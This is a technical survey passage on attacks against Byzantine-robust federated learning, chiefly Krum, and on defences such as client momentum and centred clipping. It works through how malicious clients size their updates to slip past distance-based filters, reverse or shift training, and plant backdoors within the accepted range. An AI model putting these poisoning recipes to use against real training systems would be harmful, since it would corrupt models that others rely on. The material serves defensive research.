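An honest update has a squared length of about ‖g‖² + ds², where g is the true gradient. The malicious update's is about ‖g‖² + γ² if g is small on the chosen coordinate. The two are equal when γ = s√d. The honest update's length comes partly from small errors on every coordinate, which the malicious update replaces with a single large error.

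In the digit classifier, where the spread is 6.6, an attacker could therefore change one parameter's update by nearly 6.6 without sending an unusually long vector. Honest clients typically differ by about 0.01 on a single parameter. Clipping would shorten the malicious update no more than the honest ones, and a server that drops the f longest updates would not be especially likely to drop it.

A length filter limits what attackers gain from copies. At 5.2 spreads, the malicious update is much longer than the honest ones unless the gradient is very large, so a server that drops the longest updates would remove all the copies. To pass both filters, the attackers have to stay at or slightly below one spread. With 80,000 parameters, that reduces the shift in the targeted parameter from 1,470s to about 283s, which is still far outside the honest range.

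*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) suggests that the difficulty with length filters goes beyond this construction. It studies linear and logistic regression, two simple models in which each prediction depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. Training combines the gradients of individual data points, either by clipping them to a fixed length and averaging, or by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to them all. Hoang proved that, given enough honest data whose inputs favour no particular direction, attackers can almost always make any model they like a stationary point once the number of parameters reaches 169H²/P², where H and P are the numbers of honest and poisoned data points. With one poisoned point for every hundred honest ones, this is about 1.7 million parameters.

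The reason is similar to the one above. In high dimensions, each honest gradient is nearly perpendicular to the direction the model should move, so it contributes little progress for its length, while attackers can point all their gradients the same way. By this reasoning, a poisoned point can do √d times as much to mislead the model as an honest point does to inform it. The theorem does not cover Krum or neural networks.

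### What the attacker has to know and compute

As described, the attack requires knowing every honest update, but El Mhamdi and colleagues say that malicious clients may not need to spy on the others if they estimate the true gradient from their own data.

If 9 of the 39 clients are malicious and average nine honestly computed gradients, the error in their estimate adds ds²/9 to their squared distance from each honest client. By the formula, the limit on one coordinate then falls only from 379s to about 368s. They can estimate s from the same nine gradients. A lone attacker starts with only one ordinary gradient and would need a larger sample. Both calculations assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution.

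The computation needed to attack Krum is a weaker obstacle than two later papers imply. Damaskinos and colleagues write that only a powerful adversary can attack a rule like Krum. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that finding the most harmful vector the rule would accept takes about 10²⁰ operations per round, for 100 clients, a billion parameters and a precision of one in a billion. They conclude that Krum's weaker guarantee can be enough against attackers whose resources are comparable to the server's. But the single-coordinate attack has only one unknown, γ, and an attacker can work out its approximate limit from n, f and an estimate of the noise. The attacker doesn't need nine digits of precision either, because a γ 1% below the limit does almost as much harm.

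### The 2018 experiments

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a network with about a million parameters. The Krum test had 21 honest clients and 18 malicious ones, and the attack continued for all 1,000 rounds, which the paper calls epochs. They also tested two other rules. The medoid rule picks the update with the smallest sum of distances to all the others. Brute examines every possible group of n−f updates and averages the group whose two most distant members are closest together. For comparison, they trained a model on the average of the honest updates alone.

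At epoch 1000, accuracy under Krum had fallen by 33%. The medoid rule produced no useful model at all. Only Brute preserved the accuracy.

Brute had an easier test, however. The number of groups it has to examine grows so quickly that with 57 clients, 27 of them attackers, a single round would take more than five months at a billion groups per second. It therefore ran with 6 honest and 5 malicious clients, and each honest client used 256 images per update instead of 128, which makes the updates less noisy.

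The same comparison of distances shows that the medoid rule would accept a deviation of about 9.4 spreads in this test, and Krum about 4.2. Brute would accept one spread, but it would then average the five malicious updates with one honest update, reducing the deviation to 0.83 spreads. Brute's spread was also smaller because of the larger samples, so the attack on Krum could be about seven times as strong as the attack on Brute. This matches the order in which the rules failed, so Brute's success may owe as much to the small deviation as to the rule. When the initial learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was raised from 0.1 to 0.5, all three rules ended with ineffective models.

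The 33% is also an uncertain measure of the attack's effect on Krum, because the paper shows no run of Krum without an attack. The reference run averages 21 updates per round while Krum uses one, so some of the difference could come from the extra noise in a single update, which would be present even if every client were honest.

A malicious share of 18 in 39 is 46%, close to the most that Krum can tolerate even in theory, and the formula shows that the limit rises steeply there. The runs with 30 honest and 9 malicious clients, a share of 23%, are more informative about plausible attacks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a network of about 80,000 parameters, Krum and the medoid rule both failed at an initial learning rate of 1. At 0.2 both rules withstood the attack, but the model learned more slowly than it should have. On CIFAR-10, at an initial rate of 0.25, the attack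 again harmed both. Only Bulyan, the researchers' own rule, which adds a check on each coordinate, was unaffected on either task. (In a separate MNIST run with 27 attackers out of 57, accuracy did not recover after the attack stopped at epoch 50.)

The server multiplies the update by the learning rate, so a deviation of 379s moves the parameter by 379s in one round at a rate of 1, and by 76s at 0.2. The learning rate also helps explain how a harmful update can meet the first condition of Krum's guarantee, a positive inner product with the true gradient. One average coordinate makes up so little of the gradient that even a deviation of 1.3 spreads in the wrong direction leaves the inner product positive whenever ‖g‖ exceeds about 1.3s, which is tiny compared with the spread. But the inner product predicts the change in loss only for small steps. Over a longer step, the curvature of the loss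 dominates. Its contribution grows with the square of the learning rate, while progress along the gradient grows only in proportion to the rate, so a fivefold cut in the rate makes the curvature's contribution five times smaller relative to that progress.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also state that a single malicious client is enough to make training under the known robust rules produce a useless model. The formula partly supports this, because one client among any number can move a coordinate by almost s√d. But all their experiments against Krum used at least 9 attackers, so the experiments do not show that a deviation of this size from one client would ruin training.

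### Concentrated attacks beyond a single coordinate

Krum can reject a malicious update that changes only a few parameters. In the four-client experiments in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, one malicious client tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer when its input contains a certain trigger. The attack succeeded 94.9% of the time when the server averaged the updates and 6.4% of the time under Krum. The paper describes the backdoor as a low-dimensional change that still moved the update far enough from the honest ones for Krum to reject it consistently. The attacker had not taken the essential step in the 2018 attack, which is to fit the size of the change to Krum's limit.

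A more practical objection is that a parameter hundreds of standard deviations out of line is easy to find if someone checks for it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Seesaw Model Attack Algorithm for Distributed Learning*, trace the attack to the same ambiguity in the distance and observe that checking for large differences on single coordinates would counter it.

The attacker can respond by changing several thousand chosen parameters moderately. In their main attack, Özfatura and colleagues shift most parameters by a small fraction of a standard deviation and a small selected group by 1.5 standard deviations. They select this group with a method from network pruning that identifies the parameters whose removal would most harm the network's performance, and they add layers known to be sensitive. A value 1.5 standard deviations from the mean is not unusual for any one parameter, and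 the group is small enough that its changes add little to the total distance.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum on the server and 25 clients, 5 of them malicious. All clients' data came from the same distribution. Accuracy was 89.2% without an attack. It fell to 55.8% when the malicious clients shifted every parameter by the same small number of standard deviations, and to 15.5% when they added the larger shifts on the selected parameters. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

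## Reversed, shifted and optimised updates that Krum selects

Krum limits how far the selected update can lie from the honest mean, but not in which direction. The single-coordinate attack puts all of that distance into one parameter. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers found that attackers can also reverse the update's direction, shift every parameter slightly, or choose the most damaging direction for a given task. Several of these attacks remain standard tests. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses three of them as representative threats.

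### A short step backwards

In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out that a bound on distance does not determine the direction in which the model moves. They therefore call a rule robust only if its average output E[F] does not point against the true gradient g, that is, if ⟨g, E[F]⟩ ≥ 0. When the gradient is small relative to the accepted distance, a malicious update can stay within that distance and still point backwards. They call this attack inner-product manipulation.

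Krum provably meets a stricter condition, the first part of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, but only while the gradient is long enough compared with the noise. Xie and colleagues note that this cannot last. They dispute that a bounded distance is enough to make training secure, but they do not dispute the earlier theorems.

In the attack, every malicious client sends −ε times the honest mean, where ε is positive. Suppose five honest clients send −0.5, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.18, and two malicious clients both send −0.2. With n = 7 and f = 2, Krum again counts three neighbours.

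| Update | Three nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 | 0.34 |
| **−0.2** (malicious, sent twice) | −0.2, −0.1, −0.5 | **0.10** |
| −0.1 | −0.2, −0.2, 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.4, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.2, −0.1, 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 | 1.74 |

Krum selects −0.2, a short update that points the wrong way. If the attackers had reversed the mean and made it ten times as long, their updates at −1.8 would have scored 4.58, too high for Krum to select. Krum would then have selected the honest −0.1, so noise alone can also move the model backwards for a round. But noise changes sign from round to round, while attackers can push the model backwards every time.

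Blanchard and colleagues tested a similar attack in 2017, in which an omniscient attacker reversed the gradient, scaled it to a large length and sent it. Krum withstood it. Xie and colleagues attribute the different outcome to the length of the reversed update.

They tested the short version on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 11 of them malicious. Each honest client computed its update from 50 images, and the attack began only after the model had made some progress. They ran each experiment ten times and also trained with Krum without attackers, a comparison the 2018 experiments lacked. Training under Krum failed when ε was small, and even at ε = 1, but Krum withstood the attack when ε was large. The largest value they tried was 10.

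The accepted deviation explains this pattern. An update of −εg lies (1+ε)‖g‖ from the honest mean, and with 11 malicious clients out of 25 Krum accepts deviations of up to about 3.3 spreads. The attack therefore works as long as the gradient is short enough:

| ε | Krum selects the reversed update while the gradient is shorter than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 spreads |
| 0.5 | 2.2 spreads |
| 1 | 1.7 spreads |
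| 10 | 0.3 spreads |

The experimental results are consistent with a gradient that was mostly between 0.3 and 1.7 spreads long. For these numbers of clients, the bound of Bareilles and colleagues guarantees that Krum's average output points the right way only once the gradient exceeds about 5.2 spreads, so the guarantee does not apply to the attack.

Xie and colleagues also prove that the attack works, but the theorem covers a narrower case than the experiment. Writing v̄ for the honest mean, they assume that:

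- n − 2f = 3, so the malicious clients are as numerous as Krum allows;
- every honest update lies within ‖v̄‖ of v̄;
- any two honest updates are at least β apart, and ε‖v̄‖ is no larger than β;
- n − f > 2(ε+2)²/ε² + 2.

A malicious update's score then includes f−1 zero distances to its copies and two distances to honest updates, each at most (2+ε)‖v̄‖. An honest update's score includes n−f−2 distances, each at least ε‖v̄‖. With enough clients, these small distances add up to more than the two large ones, so Krum selects the reversed update.

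For ε = 1, the last assumption requires at least 21 honest clients and 18 malicious ones. For ε = 0.1, it requires at least 885 honest and 882 malicious clients. The theorem requires more clients for smaller reversals, although these get past Krum more easily, because the proof uses ε‖v̄‖ as the smallest possible distance between honest updates and so greatly underestimates honest scores when ε is small. The second assumption also restricts the theorem to rounds in which the gradient is at least about as long as the spread, but the attack is easiest in later rounds, when the gradient is shorter. The experiment had only 14 honest clients, and with that number the theorem does not cover any ε below about 1.4.

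An attacker has to know something about the server's rule to choose ε. Xie and colleagues also attacked the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter separately. Long reversed updates would fail against Krum, but in their analysis these are the dangerous ones for the median, because they push it to the edge of the honest values.

### A small shift in every parameter

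In the *A Little Is Enough* attack, the malicious clients estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter's honest values. They all then send μ + zσ for every parameter, regardless of the gradient's direction.

The rule for choosing z comes from an attack on the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter and averages the rest. To control the middle of the ranking, the f attackers among n clients need a majority, so some honest clients must send even more extreme values than theirs. The attackers need s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f such clients. They take the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n−s)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, s is 2 and z is 1.75.

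When a smaller share of clients is malicious, this rule gives much smaller shifts. With 12 attackers out of 51 clients, z is about 0.6. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives a version that divides by the number of honest clients, n−f, because only they can supply the more extreme values. This change lowers the two figures to about 1.43 and 0.36. However, the experiments in *A Little Is Enough* used shifts of 1 and 1.5 with 51 clients, about a fifth to a quarter of them malicious, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* also uses 1.5. Results reported under the same attack name can therefore come from attacks that differ in strength by a factor of four.

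When 20% of 51 clients are malicious, Krum accepts a deviation of up to about 1.3 standard deviations, so a shift of one standard deviation is within the limit. *A Little Is Enough* tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network that reached 59.6% accuracy without attackers. The accuracy drops it reports must be relative to that figure, since the 66% drop for Krum would otherwise exceed the network's original accuracy.

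| Aggregation rule | Relative drop in accuracy | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the clients shift every parameter by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.2 standard deviations. The trimmed mean discards some honest values and so dilutes the shift less. Bulyan first uses Krum to choose a smaller set of updates, in which the malicious share can rise to nearly half. Krum applies a single update, so if that update is malicious, the model receives the full shift.

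Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. When every client shifted its parameters by one standard deviation and the server averaged them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 20.9%. Accuracy under Krum with 20% malicious clients was almost the same, as one would expect if Krum selected a malicious update in nearly every round.

Averaging is still no defence against a single very large update. The paper suggests that attackers who do not know which aggregation rule the server uses could have one client send such an update and the others apply the small shift.

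Krum lost 33% of its accuracy when only 5% of the clients were malicious. This fits the calculation that a lone attacker can deviate from the honest mean by a full spread. Against Krum, only one malicious client has to send the shifted update. The other malicious clients mainly help estimate the mean and standard deviation.

The formula for the limit is approximate. *A Little Is Enough* reports that on MNIST, with 12 malicious clients out of 51, Krum selected updates shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, which is above the calculated limit of about 1.36.

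The small shift does damage by accumulating over many rounds, without reversing the direction of the update. The malicious update includes the honest mean, and a shift with the same sign on every parameter is nearly perpendicular to a gradient whose coordinates have mixed signs. The update's inner product with the true gradient therefore stays positive in most rounds, and the attack would usually satisfy the criterion of Xie and colleagues. After 100 rounds, independent noise of one standard deviation per round adds up to about ten standard deviations, while a constant shift of the same size adds up to 100. The honest part of the update pulls the model back, but it balances the shift only where the honest gradient is also z spreads long. If Krum selects the shifted update every time, training cannot settle at a stationary point of the honest clients' loss.

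Attackers can also use the permitted range to plant a backdoor. They train a copy of the model on images with a trigger, penalising changes to its parameters, then force each parameter back to within z standard deviations of the honest mean. With 24% of clients malicious and z at 0.2, the backdoor worked on 95.1% of triggered CIFAR-10 images under Krum and 7.3% under averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to 52.5% under Krum. The backdoor attack in the aircraft-engine experiments did not force parameters back into the permitted range.

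### Searching for the largest update that Krum selects

A fixed shift leaves some of the accepted distance unused. An attacker who knows that the server uses Krum can run Krum itself and find out how far an update may go. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* introduced this method, which later papers call the Fang attack after its first author. In each round:

1. The attacker finds the sign of the change that training would make to each parameter without an attack.
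2. It starts from the current model and moves every parameter by the same amount, λ, against that sign.
3. It sets λ to an upper limit calculated from the honest updates, runs Krum, and halves λ until Krum selects the malicious update.
4. One client sends this update, and the other malicious clients send vectors very close to it.

The supporting vectors lower the main update's score as exact copies would, but are not trivial to detect. The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. With this support, the main update has to be close to only 59 of the 80 honest updates.

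On MNIST, the attack raised a neural network's error rate under Krum from 0.11 to 0.77, or to 0.75 when the attacker knew only the data and updates of its own 20 clients. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in ten classes, the error rose from 0.16 to 0.91, or to 0.90 with the same limited knowledge, which is no better than random guessing. Cruder attacks barely changed the error on either task. On MNIST, Krum's error was 0.10 when attackers sent random updates drawn from the honest distribution, and also when they trained on wrong labels.

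Partial knowledge limits the attacker only slightly, because it mainly needs to know whether each parameter would increase or decrease, and it can work this out for many parameters from its own clients' data. In a test against the trimmed mean, an attacker controlling 20 of 100 clients guessed the direction correctly for 76% of the parameters. Against Krum, if the attacker finds no harmful update that would be selected over its own clients' honest updates, it adds another copy of the malicious update and tries again.

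Keeping the best model instead of the last one helped only slightly, with error rates of 0.70 and 0.69 for full-knowledge and partial-knowledge attacks. Rolling back after a sudden rise in training error would not help, because that error kept falling during the attack.

An attacker benefits from knowing which aggregation rule the server uses. In tests with logistic regression, updates designed for Krum raised the model's error from 0.14 to 0.70 under Krum, but only from 0.12 to 0.15 under the trimmed mean. Updates designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on the error under Krum.

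Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, improved the search. Halving λ until the first success can leave it at little more than half the largest value Krum would accept. Their algorithm increases the deviation again after each success and decreases it after each failure, in ever smaller steps. It starts from the honest mean instead of the old model, and they choose one of three directions to suit the task: opposite to the mean, to the signs of its coordinates, or to the vector of standard deviations.

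On MNIST with Krum and 20% malicious clients, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack reduced accuracy by 33.9 percentage points and the Fang attack reduced it by 20.5. When the attackers saw only their own clients' updates, the reductions were 24.1 and 17.4 points. The Fang attack had reduced accuracy by 66 points in its original test, where half of each digit's images went to a particular group of clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr gave every client data from the same distribution, and note that the Fang attack works well on the original paper's artificially divided data but poorly on theirs. Much of the original damage may therefore have depended on differences between clients' data.

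In their comparison of directions, pushing directly against the honest mean reduced Krum's accuracy on Purchase, a shopping dataset with 100 classes, to about 1%, which is random guessing. On MNIST, the same direction improved Krum's accuracy. This is probably because the honest mean there was longer than the deviation Krum accepted, so subtracting part of it left a shorter update that still pointed the same way and had less noise than any single honest update.

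#### Attacks that do not need to know the rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed two attacks for servers that keep their rule secret. In both, all malicious clients send the same vector, the honest mean plus a push in the chosen direction. The attacks differ in how they limit the size of the push:

- **Min-Max** keeps the malicious update's distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates.
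- **Min-Sum** keeps the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates within the largest such sum for any honest update.

If all honest updates are about equally far apart, both limits come to about one spread. Krum accepts an update at that distance even from a single malicious client, which explains why these attacks can succeed against it without using its formula. An attacker who controls 20 of 100 clients and knows the formula can go to about 1.28 spreads, so not knowing it reduces the distance by roughly a fifth.

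*FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum did not work in more realistic federated learning, even when the server had no defence. Earlier tests mostly used single gradients or updates from few training steps. Clients that train for longer move the model further, and the differences between their updates can be small in comparison. Attackers who push against the mean then send only a small negative multiple of the honest update, which is too small to cancel the other clients' progress.

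This objection applies more to averaging than to Krum. With 20% of clients malicious, attackers must reverse the honest mean and scale it by more than four before the average points backwards. Krum applies only the selected update, so any negative multiple of the honest mean moves the model backwards. But if the honest mean is longer than the deviation Krum accepts, the multiple stays positive and the attack fails against Krum too, as apparently happened on MNIST. Longer local training could therefore protect against reversal, but tests with single gradients would not show this.

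### Attackers without accomplices

Most of these attacks have malicious clients send identical or nearly identical updates, so in practice the clients have to communicate. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied only one malicious client among ten. It could not see the others' current updates. It aimed to make the model label one particular image of a sandal as a sneaker while classifying everything else correctly.

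The attacker alternates between a step that makes the model mislabel the chosen image and training on its ordinary data. The ordinary training includes a penalty for moving away from the other clients' average update in the previous round. The attacker multiplies the mislabelling step by ten against plain averaging, to make up for the nine honest clients. A factor of two was enough against Krum, because the server applies the selected update without averaging it with others.

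Krum selected the malicious client in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model learned the wrong label while remaining accurate on other images. Choosing at random among the ten clients would have selected it about four times. Much of the difference is probably due to the client staying near the previous round's average, which gives it much the same advantage as starting from the honest mean. Bhagoji and colleagues add that a less restrained version of their attack can cause training under Krum to produce a poor model.

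#### What attackers lose when they cannot coordinate

Submitting copies of the malicious update helps an attacker less than the attack descriptions suggest, unless a very large share of the clients is malicious. Without copies, the maximum distance at which Krum still selects the malicious update falls by about a fifth when 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and by four fifths when 27 of 57 are.

The greater difficulty for a malicious client is the noise in its own update. Suppose each malicious client adds the same push, Δ, to its honest update. Its squared distance from an honest client is then about 2ds² + ‖Δ‖², compared with 2ds² between two honest clients, where d is the number of parameters and s is the standard deviation of the noise in each. Any push therefore makes its expected score worse than an honest client's, and Krum would select it only by chance. To use the distance that Krum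 accepts, the client first has to remove its noise, either by computing its gradient on a much larger sample or by using an average from an earlier round, as Bhagoji and colleagues did.

The short reversal avoids this difficulty. If each attacker sends −0.1 times its own update, it also shrinks its noise to a tenth. The malicious updates all end up close to zero, and therefore close to one another, without the attackers communicating. In the setting of Xie and colleagues, where 11 of 25 clients are malicious, the same distance calculation gives almost the same limit as for exact copies. Krum selects one of the reversed updates as long as the gradient is shorter than about three spreads. A rule against near-identical updates would hardly help, because the attackers don't coordinate and could add a little noise.

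*XFED* tested attackers who do not communicate with each other. Each trains honestly on its own data, then moves the result backwards by a distance it estimates from recent changes in the global model. In *XFED*'s formulas, clients send their full parameters, and the strongest version of the attack shifts these towards zero. Because every client received the same model, the attackers push in nearly the same direction without coordinating.

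The experiments include Multi-Krum but not Krum. They also repeat the older attacks against newer defences, which helps check whether the results from 2019 to 2021 still hold. FLAME discards updates that are too far from the current model, using a threshold that adapts to each round. FLTrust compares updates with one that the server computes on a small trusted dataset. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on MNIST and then CIFAR-10 when 20% of clients are malicious.

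| Attack | Averaging | Multi-Krum | FLAME | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | 5.0 / 38.9 | 7.7 / 22.4 | 11.3 / 62.2 | 7.4 / 8.7 |
| Fang | 85.2 / 72.2 | 11.9 / 12.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Min-Max | 17.7 / 22.1 | 9.1 / 20.6 | 34.1 / 28.4 | 8.3 / 7.7 |
| Min-Sum | 9.4 / 23.6 | 10.3 / 18.2 | 14.9 / 28.2 | 8.2 / 6.9 |
| *XFED* | 81.4 / 76.5 | 12.5 / 21.9 | 79.2 / 67.5 | 7.4 / 8.8 |

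The older attacks still cause losses under Multi-Krum, but on MNIST these are far smaller than the 66 points that the Fang attack originally took from Krum. Some of the difference comes from Multi-Krum's averaging, and some from the data, which *XFED* distributed evenly among clients in these two tasks. The attackers who did not communicate did about as well against Multi-Krum as those who did. This is what the small advantage of copies at a 20% share would suggest. (For averaging, *XFED* used the version of the Fang attack designed for the trimmed mean.)

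Averaging lost less accuracy than Multi-Krum to the small shift on MNIST, as it had in 2019, but considerably more on CIFAR-10. Whether using no defence works best against *A Little Is Enough* therefore depends on the task. Averaging also collapsed under the attackers who did not communicate, while Multi-Krum lost between 10 and 22 points to them across all the tasks in the main comparison.

The size of the backward step affects how much damage the attack does, as the distance argument predicts. *XFED* sets the size with a multiplier, normally 4. On MNIST, Multi-Krum lost 4.1 points with the multiplier at 0, 12.5 at 4, and only 1.2 at 100, where the malicious updates were too far away to be selected.

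Older attacks may also be weakened by inconsistency over time. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue in *PoisonedFL* that these attacks coordinate malicious clients only within a round, so their effects partly cancel from one round to the next. Their attack uses fake clients that push in a consistent direction throughout training. In *XFED*'s tests, however, it lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by only 4.7 points on MNIST and 3.5 on CIFAR-10, since consistency does not help much if the server rejects most of the updates.

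*XFED* recommends FLTrust where the server can collect a small trusted dataset, and otherwise Multi-Krum, provided that fewer than 20% of the clients are malicious. That condition is harder to meet when only some clients take part in each round. On Purchase, Multi-Krum lost 17.5 points to the uncoordinated attack when all 100 clients took part in every round, and 40.2 points when the server drew 100 clients per round from 10,000. The loss to Min-Max rose from 9.5 to 42.5 points. A fifth of all clients were malicious in both cases, but a random sample of 100 contains more than 20 malicious clients in over 40% of rounds, which violates Multi-Krum's assumption if the server has set f to 20.

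## The view that less noise among honest updates repairs distance-based rules

The limits on what an attacker can get past Krum, including the bound by Bareilles and colleagues on Krum's error and the deviation available to the single-coordinate attack, are all multiples of the spread among honest updates. Halving that spread would halve the attacker's room. On this view, the attacks reveal a problem with noisy updates more than with Krum, and the remedy is to make honest updates more alike before the server compares them. Larger samples do this slowly and require much more computation. Clients or the server can also average updates they already have, over time or across clients.

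### Averaging each client's gradients over time

With client momentum, each client keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that average to the server. If gₜ is the client's gradient in round t, it sends

mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1−β)·gₜ,

starting from m₀ = 0. The coefficient β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old average the client keeps. The server then runs Krum on these averages.

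A gradient that is k rounds old has weight (1−β)βᵏ in the average. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance shrinks by the sum of the squared weights:

(1−β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1−β)/(1+β).

For β = 0.9 this is 1/19, so the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of √19, or about 4.4. For β = 0.99 the factor is about 14. A gradient that changes slowly keeps almost its full length, because the weights add up to 1.

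The deviation that Krum accepts falls by the same factor. In the digit classifier, β = 0.9 reduces the spread from 6.6 to about 1.5. When 11 of 25 clients reverse the honest mean at full length, Krum selects the reversed update only while the gradient is shorter than 0.39 times the original spread, down from 1.7 times. A small constant shift also does less damage, because the honest gradient can balance it at a point where that gradient is about 4.4 times smaller.

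The averaging must happen before Krum compares the updates. If the server applied momentum to Krum's output instead, Krum would still be comparing noisy gradients, and averaging would not remove a bias that the attackers repeat every round.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested momentum against the small shift and the short reversal. They describe it as increasing the variance of the updates while reducing the ratio of that variance to their norm. This description fits the common form of momentum that omits the factor 1−β. With β = 0.9, this form multiplies the noise by 2.3 and a steady gradient by 10, so the noise is again 4.4 times smaller relative to the gradient.

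The experiments covered six defences in 736 configurations, each run five times. Where an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, momentum consistently raised it again, by at least 20% in more than 60% of these cases. In a substantial minority, the gain was smaller than the loss caused by the attack.

The single-coordinate attack also remains largely effective with momentum. With 9 malicious clients out of 39 and 80,000 parameters, the accepted change to one parameter falls from 379 to about 87 standard deviations of an ordinary honest gradient. Clients would have to average over roughly 8,000 rounds to reduce it to 3.

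### The cost of old gradients

A running average is always somewhat out of date, because the model has changed since the clients computed the gradients in it. Those gradients are β/(1−β) rounds old on average, which is 9 rounds for β = 0.9 and 99 for β = 0.99.

A higher β brings the honest clients' averages closer together, which leaves less room for an attacker, but takes their mean further from the current gradient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* balances these effects by setting β = √(1−24γL), where γ is the learning rate and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. This makes 1−β approximately 12γL. Over the average age of a gradient, the model moves by about γ/(1−β) times the length of a typical aggregate, so the true gradient changes by at most about a twelfth of the aggregate's length. Under this rule, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 requires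 a learning rate about ten times smaller, so the model moves more slowly.

The paper proves that, with this choice, enough rounds of training can bring the expected squared gradient as close to zero as desired, provided that honest clients share a data distribution and fewer than half of all clients are malicious. The result holds for six aggregation rules, including a variant of Krum. As the planned number of rounds grows, the learning rate falls, β approaches 1 and the noise keeps shrinking. The result therefore avoids the main weakness of the 2017 guarantee, whose noise condition fails once the gradient becomes small, and is the best theoretical argument for momentum.

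The same theorem makes Krum look inefficient. When attackers are few, its bound for Krum grows with the square root of the number of clients, whereas ordinary averaging improves with more clients. The growth comes at least partly from measuring disagreement by the largest distance between two honest updates. Allouah and colleagues' later theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* uses the spread of those updates instead, and its bound for Krum does not grow with the number of clients.

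In the experiments, 15 clients trained on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, with 5 malicious clients in each case. With momentum at β = 0.99, the six rules covered by the theorem reached accuracies similar to unattacked averaging under all four attacks. Without momentum, the attacks could do serious damage, especially the small shift. Comparative gradient elimination, which drops the longest updates, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum. Less noise helps a rule whose error is limited by the differences between honest updates, but not every filter has that property.

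These results also assume that clients take part in every round. When the server samples clients, one that joins only once has no earlier gradients to average, so momentum does not reduce the noise in its update relative to the update's length.

### Why the server needs some memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, argue that without memory, no aggregation rule can prevent small biases from adding up. They consider methods, including Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, whose result would stay the same if the clients' identities were shuffled separately in each round. For every such method, they prove that there is a training problem with a single minimum where the expected loss stays above that minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. Here δ is the malicious share, σ² the variance of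 honest gradients and μ a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves.

A one-parameter example makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose that 10% of clients are malicious, and compare two situations:

- Honest clients always send 0, and malicious clients always send 10.
- Every client, honest or not, sends 10 in a random tenth of rounds and 0 in the others.

In both situations the server receives about 90% zeros and 10% tens in each round. The correct answer is the average honest gradient, which is 0 in the first situation and 1 in the second. Krum returns 0 both times, so in the second situation it never moves the model. If each client's updates are replaced by their running average, the malicious clients' averages in the first situation stay at 10 while everyone else's stay at 0, and in the second all the averages settle near 1. Krum then gives approximately the right answer in both.

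The second situation needs no attacker, and Karimireddy and colleagues reproduced something like it with real images. They made each digit in MNIST half as common as the one before and gave 16 honest clients one image each per update. Krum and the median-based rules reached about 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits. Most gradients came from those two digits and lay close together, so the rules ignored the other eight. Averaging over more images or more rounds makes each client's update represent all the digits.

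This remedy works only if the same clients stay malicious throughout training. If an attacker can control a different set of clients in each round, as in Chen and colleagues' threat model, a client's history does not help identify current attackers, and the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that attackers cannot keep changing identity.

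### Centred clipping and the attack on it

To go with client momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues propose an aggregation rule called centred clipping, which replaces Krum. The server does the following:

1. It takes the previous round's aggregate, v, as a first guess.
2. It subtracts v from each client's update and shortens the difference to a chosen length τ if it is longer.
3. It averages the n differences and adds the result to v.

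Krum uses a single client's update as the result of the round, whereas in centred clipping each client can move the result by at most τ/n. If 5 of 25 clients are malicious, together they can move it by at most τ/5. The server also computes only n distances, instead of one for every pair of clients. The proof covers malicious shares δ up to about 10% and bounds the squared error by 4,000δ times the squared distance between honest updates. Because the constant is so large, the theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating its size.

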